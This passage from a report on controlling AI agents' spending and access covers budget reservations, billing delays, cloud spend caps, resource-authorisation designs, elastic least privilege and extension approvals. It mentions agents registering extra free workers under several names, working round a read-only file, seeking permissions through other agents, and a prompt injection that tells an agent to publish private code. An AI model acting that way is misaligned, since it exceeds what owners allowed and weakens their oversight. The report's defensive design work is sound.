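where $S$ is the money spent, $R$ is the money reserved for approved actions whose final cost is still unknown, and $m(a)$ is the most that the new action could cost. On approval, the harness adds $m(a)$ to $R$. When the action finishes, it removes the reservation and adds the real cost to $S$.

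Suppose an agent with a $100 budget has spent $40 and reserved $30. An action that could cost up to $25 would bring the total to $95, so the harness approves it. A second action that could cost up to $10 would then bring the total to $105, so the harness refuses it. If the first action costs only $12, the total falls to $82 and the agent can try the second one again.

Reservations matter most when several agents spend from one budget. Suppose an agent with $100 starts ten sub-agents, and each one reads the $100 balance and commits $30. Each stays within the balance it read, but together they commit $300. With shared reservations, the first three sub-agents reserve $90, and the harness refuses the other seven because a fourth reservation would bring the total to $120. The harness has to check the balance and record the reservation in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two sub-agents could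 both pass the check before the harness records either reservation.

The rule also needs a maximum cost for every action. For a model call, the harness can calculate this from the length of the prompt, the longest reply it will accept and the price per token. A rented machine has no maximum cost unless it has an end time. If a machine costs $2 an hour and shuts down automatically after five hours, the harness can reserve $10 and require a new approval for a sixth hour.

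When a provider doesn't reply to a request, the software in Zhu and Wang's design for authorising acquired resources treats the outcome as unknown. It queries the provider and reuses the same identifier when it retries, so that the provider can recognise the repeat. The reservation should stay in place until the outcome is known. This design might have prevented some of the duplicates in the DN42 case, where the agent repeatedly deployed the same template, but only if the software had recognised each deployment as a repeat of the first.

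The budget $B$ can also change during a job. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, gives a hypothetical example. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During a negotiation that lasts several days, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller has accepted the deal, and the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

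The reservation rule prevents this mistake only if the software looks up $B$ again at each commitment. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend rechecking permissions at every sensitive action, especially after a delay or a handover between agents. They also suggest a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final, which would help when the owner notices the error too late for a check to prevent it.

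Reservations hold back money that the agent may never need. If sub-agents reserve $30 each but usually spend $10, seven of the ten have to wait while about $60 sits unused. Most of them can start once the first bills settle, so the job takes longer but still gets done.

### How late the bill arrives

Many spending limits depend on billing data, which arrive late. If an agent spends at a rate $r$ and the data arrive after a delay $d$, it spends another $r \times d$ after crossing the limit. The DN42 bill of $6,531.30 in about a day averaged $272 an hour. At that rate, a 12-hour delay would have allowed about $3,266 in spending beyond the limit.

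Delays of this length are normal. AWS updates the billing data behind its budgets at least once a day and refreshes the budgets up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. According to Snowflake's *Cost management* (2025), customers of that cloud data company can shorten the delay by having their budgets refreshed every hour, but they pay for the extra computing power this uses.

Google introduced faster limits for some services in July 2026. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, describes spend caps, which block further use of a service once its monthly costs reach a set amount. For AI services, the caps take effect within minutes. The table shows how much an agent would spend at the DN42 rate during each delay, assuming ten minutes for Google's caps.

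| Limit | Delay | Further spending at $272 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AWS billing data, at the slowest | 24 hours | $6,531 |
| AWS budgets | 8 to 12 hours | $2,177 to $3,266 |
| Snowflake budgets, hourly setting | 1 hour | $272 |
| Nambi's spend caps | Minutes | $45 |
| A check before each purchase | None | None |

These figures assume a steady rate. If the DN42 agent's duplicate machines accumulated during the day, it was spending faster at the end, and a late alert would have allowed more spending than the average rate implies.

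Lowering the alert threshold doesn't always keep spending within budget. To keep the total within $B$, the threshold has to be at most $B - rd$, where $r$ is the hourly rate of spending and $d$ is the delay in hours. With a $1,000 budget, a 12-hour delay and the DN42 rate, that is $1,000 minus $3,266, which is negative, so no threshold is low enough. The owner has to limit the rate of spending instead. To keep the excess below $100 with the same delay, the agent must not spend more than $8.33 an hour, which is enough for four machines at $2 an hour each.

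AWS customers can limit the rate of spending by blocking expensive types of machine for a whole account. Tobias Schmidt, a consultant whose advice InfoQ reports, recommends this for accounts that agents use. With such a block in place, the DN42 agent's request for machines with 48 processors would have failed immediately. The agent might still have run up charges for the other services in its template, because the block covers only machines. The block also doesn't limit how many small machines an agent can rent if it gets stuck in a loop.

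Schmidt also recommends alerts on the launch of large machines. AWS records a launch within minutes, though the cost can take a day to appear. Someone still has to respond to the alert, but they can do so most of a day sooner. AWS can also respond automatically, by applying a policy that stops an account from obtaining more resources once a budget reaches its threshold. But this response depends on the same delayed cost data, and the policy doesn't switch off machines that are already running.

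### Spending that a cap doesn't cover

A limit on renting machines doesn't cap spending on models. InfoQ describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Thieves stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 in a day by calling Claude models through Bedrock, an AWS service that didn't require them to rent machines. The agency had meant to use a small, cheap model and expected to pay less than $100, but its keys gave access to every model on the service.

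The opposite gap is more relevant to agents that run short of computing power. Suppose the agent cleaning sales records has a $5 cap on tokens. It spends 40 cents writing and running a command that rents ten machines at $2 an hour each. If nobody switches them off for twelve hours, they cost $240, while $4.60 of the token budget remains. The cap works as designed, but it limits only the agent's internal budget, and the machines are charged to the external one.

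A token cap can even increase the bill if the agent reaches it before releasing its machines. The harness ends the run, but the machines continue to incur charges because no agent is left to switch them off. An automatic shut-off time on every machine would prevent this. Sub-agents can also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped, so Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass down to every sub-agent, that each one have a maximum lifetime, and that the platform limit how many can run at once.

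Google's spend caps have a gap of this kind too. Nambi lists four supported services, two for using AI models and agents and two for running customers' programs, but the list doesn't include ordinary rented machines. Each cap covers one service in one project for a calendar month, so an agent that can use several projects needs a cap in each. Even then, the agent could spend a month's allowance in an hour. Once a cap takes effect, the block stays until a person lifts it with one click. An agent with enough access to the billing settings might be able to lift it too, so the owner should not give the agent that permission.

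### Access that costs nothing

A spending limit can't control what an agent may access, because the price of access is unrelated to the power it gives. In an earlier example, a twenty-dollar machine came with an administrator's credential. Zhu and Wang give two more examples. In the first, a task allows one active worker (an agent or program that acts for the user), but the agent signs up for four free ones under four names. No budget could stop this, because the agent spends nothing. In the second, the agent buys a credential and gets a refund that restores its budget, but the credential still works.

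Zhu and Wang's solution separates obtaining a resource from being allowed to use it. If the agent cleaning sales records tried to add a second machine, the process would have six steps.

1. *Propose.* The agent describes the machine it wants and its purpose, and the software checks the request against what the task allows.
2. *Reserve.* The software sets aside the money, or whatever else the purchase will use.
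3. *Dispatch.* It sends the order to the cloud provider.
4. *Quarantine.* The provider returns a machine and its access keys, and the software keeps them where the agent can't reach them.
5. *Resolve.* The software asks the provider what this machine can actually do, including which data it can read and which networks it can reach. If the provider can't supply some detail, the software assumes the widest access that detail could allow, or refuses the machine.
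6. *Activate.* The software considers the machine together with everything the agent already has. If the combination is acceptable, the agent receives a reference that works only through the software, and never the keys themselves.

The last step checks the combination of permissions, because two that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An owner might let an agent read private customer data or publish on the company's website, but not both. A list of allowed permissions would let the agent do both, because each request would be approved separately. The software also repeats its checks every time the agent uses the machine, so an owner can withdraw a permission while a job is still running.

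Zhu and Wang prove that the design has eight safety properties, including that a refund never frees up room for another credential. The proofs depend on eleven assumptions, the most demanding of which is that every acquisition and every use passes through the software. Their design for existing coding tools leaves out ordinary command-line access and direct network connections, which many agents use for most of their work. An agent that can run any command could find a colleague's key in a file and use it without sending a request through the software. The proofs also assume that the provider reports a resource's powers accurately and that the software can detect when two accounts belong to the same person or agent.

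Their tests covered five kinds of resource: paid services, usage quotas, computing environments, credentials and new agents. The software accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test, it controlled real containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases started a container without authorisation. The tests used no AI model, and the researchers chose the unsafe cases in advance as examples of what their rules should catch. The tests are good evidence that the software follows its design, but they don't measure how it would handle an agent that looks for a way around it, or how often it would block useful work.

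Cloud providers already have parts of such a system. Zhu and Wang point out that AWS requires one permission to launch a machine and another to give that machine an identity with its own access rights. An owner can therefore let an agent rent machines without letting it choose what those machines can access.

### Access that expires

An agent may need extra access for only a few minutes of a long job. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose granting that access only while the agent needs it. Least privilege is the security principle that nobody should have more access than the job requires. In the elastic version, an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow others from the envelope, a larger set that the owner approved in advance. A ceiling rules out some actions and combinations completely.

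Borrowing uses up a budget measured in units of access rather than money. The agent pays at the rate

$$\rho = s \sum_g h_g w_g$$

for the borrowed permissions $g$. The weight $w_g$ is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The factor $s$ rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. With one of the three, $s$ is 1.5. With two, it is 3, and the software refuses the third whatever the agent's budget.

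In the paper's example, an agent has to repair a public software project. Read access uses 1.5 units a minute, while read and write access together use 12. The agent reads for six minutes, then adds write access for another six, during which the two together use a slightly higher 14 units a minute. It then gives up both, having used 93 units in total. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units and given the agent write access for more than three times as long.

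In the second part of the example, an attacker uses a public comment to instruct the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The ceiling blocks publication, and the budget stops the agent after it has gained access to eight of the user's private projects. It can still read each of them for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to copy them. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limits exposure rather than harm, and recommend putting anything irreversible under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

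The two designs would work well together. Zhu and Wang's design controls whether an agent may use a newly acquired resource, and the elastic design limits how long the agent keeps permitted access. Neither replaces a spending limit, and both fail if the agent can get resources through a route that the software doesn't control.

Elastic least privilege could also penalize an agent that estimates badly. If the agent expects to need write access for five minutes and needs thirty, it has to keep renewing that access, and $h_g$ rises with each request. An honest underestimate would look much like an attack. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the idea on real agents. They chose the numbers in their simulation to illustrate how it would behave, and they leave open whether agents would respond to the prices.

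### The case against tight caps

A spending cap can waste money if it is set too low. Suppose nine jobs need $4 each and a tenth needs $12. Without a cap, all ten cost $48. A cap of $10 per job stops the tenth before it finishes, so the owner pays $46 for nine completed jobs. If the owner then raises the cap and restarts the tenth job from the beginning, the total is $58.

Bhadra found a large effect of this kind by accident. In the 60 GateTruth tasks that require a model to write a chip design in one reply, the original limit was 4,096 output tokens. Three of the seven models sometimes used up the limit before producing any usable code, and GPT-5 did so on 22 tasks. When Bhadra repeated the test with a limit of 16,384, GPT-5 produced code every time. It solved 43 tasks, up from 28, and moved from fifth place to first. The four models that had never reached the old limit scored about the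 same.

The two tests weren't identical. Bhadra had improved the software that extracts code from replies, and the companies may have updated their models in the eight days between the tests. But it is hard to see why those changes would have helped mainly the models that had been running out of tokens. The result also matters for reservations, because a lower limit on reply length reduces the maximum cost that the harness has to reserve, but can cause a model that reasons at length to run out of tokens before it gives an answer.

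Tight caps also interrupt people, because someone has to decide whether to let the agent continue each time it reaches one. If requests are frequent, that person may start approving them without much thought. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Some of those approvals were surely justified, but a reviewer who expects to say yes is a weak safeguard. A cap that produces dozens of requests a day might therefore protect less than a higher one that produces two.

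The person who sets the cap faces the same forecasting problem that the cap was supposed to solve. Raising the cap doesn't always improve results. In the experiment with millions of items per job, most of the weak results stayed weak without the token cutoff.

### Choosing a cut-off

The best time limit depends on what happens to the job after it is cut off. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) studied a setup in which a small model tries to fix a software problem first. If it fails or runs out of time, a stronger model about twelve times its size starts again from the beginning. The researchers recorded both models on 466 SWE-bench problems, then used the recordings to calculate what would have happened with time limits from 0 to 120 minutes.

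| Time limit for the small model | Average time per problem |
|---|---|
| Large model only | 41.6 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 65.5 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 84.5 minutes |

Very short limits stopped the small model on problems it would have solved. The longest limit saved the most computing, 16.4% overall and 33.5% on easy problems, but it doubled the average wait. The best limit for a job therefore depends on whether its owner cares more about cost or about getting an answer soon.

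A simple calculation shows why a generous limit can be cheaper. Letting a run continue is worthwhile if

$$q(t)\,C > c$$

where $q(t)$ is the chance per hour that a run still going at time $t$ will succeed, $C$ is the cost of the fallback that success would avoid, and $c$ is the cost of another hour. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the large model used about 5.5 processor-hours per problem. If the small model runs on one processor, another hour is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 18%. When the fallback is expensive, even a struggling run can deserve more time.

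The study is less informative about the best limit than it seems, because the longest limit the researchers tried, 120 minutes, was also when they had ended all the original runs. That limit stopped nothing that the experiment hadn't already stopped, so a longer one might have saved more.

The combination also solved 73.4% of the problems, compared with 71.2% for the large model alone. It couldn't have solved fewer than the large model, because the calculation passed a problem to the large model whenever the small model's answer failed the benchmark's tests. Most users don't have tests complete enough to show whether a repair is correct, so they would miss some of the small model's wrong answers.

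This kind of cut-off is meant to save money on ordinary runs, and the value of $C$ is modest. The level of a cap that protects against a runaway agent should instead depend on how much the owner can afford to lose. One number rarely suits both purposes, so the owner could set a low checkpoint, at which the harness pauses the agent and asks whether to continue, and a much higher hard cap that nobody expects an ordinary job to reach.

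### Granting extensions

An agent that has honestly run short needs a legitimate way to get more resources, or the cap will destroy useful work. But approval can't be automatic, because a cap that the agent can always raise by asking becomes a soft limit again, as in Kornai's account of firms that expect a rescue.

The harness should request the extension while there is still enough money to save the work and release any rented machines. It should then pause the agent instead of ending the run, so that the user keeps a partial result if the request is refused and the agent doesn't have to start again if it is approved. If nobody answers within a set time, the extension shouldn't go ahead. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, unanswered requests expire after 30 minutes.

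Parkinson and colleagues recommend that the person deciding on a request see an explanation based on facts the software has recorded, such as the task and the permissions requested. A malicious instruction could control the agent's own explanation. Misestimation is another reason to use recorded facts, because an agent that always expects to need only a little more can make a series of requests that each look reasonable. A reviewer who sees the original cap, the earlier extensions and the agent's previous forecasts would notice the pattern and could ask for an estimate based on past runs.

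An extension should cover only what the job needs. In Parkinson and colleagues' design, extra budget expires and can be used only for the approved permissions, in the same session and task. A similar rule for money would let the agent keep its two-dollar-an-hour machine for three more hours but not spend the six dollars on anything else. More money also shouldn't bring more access, so the owner should decide separately whether to grant any new credential the agent needs.

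Someone with authority over the budget has to approve any extension. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent without a permission may ask another agent that has it, and that the second agent may treat the request as a legitimate instruction. An agent that has used up its budget could get an extension this way from a purchasing agent with money left. Reid and colleagues recommend checking the original user's authority at each such request and giving sub-agents narrower permissions than the agent that started them.

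Reviewers also need enough time to consider each case. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed the cap. Software could handle small, reversible extensions by a fixed rule and leave large or irreversible ones to people. To check that reviewers are paying attention, an organisation can include test requests they should refuse and count how many they approve.

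When the reviewer refuses a request, the agent should learn why and whether there is an option that needs fewer resources, so that it is less likely to treat the refusal as a fault to get round, as agents did with the read-only file. Nobody has yet tested whether such a process reduces unauthorised acquisition. Parkinson and colleagues propose a first study of the reviewers, which would measure how often people approve malicious requests when requests are grouped and explained, compared with when they appear as individual prompts.
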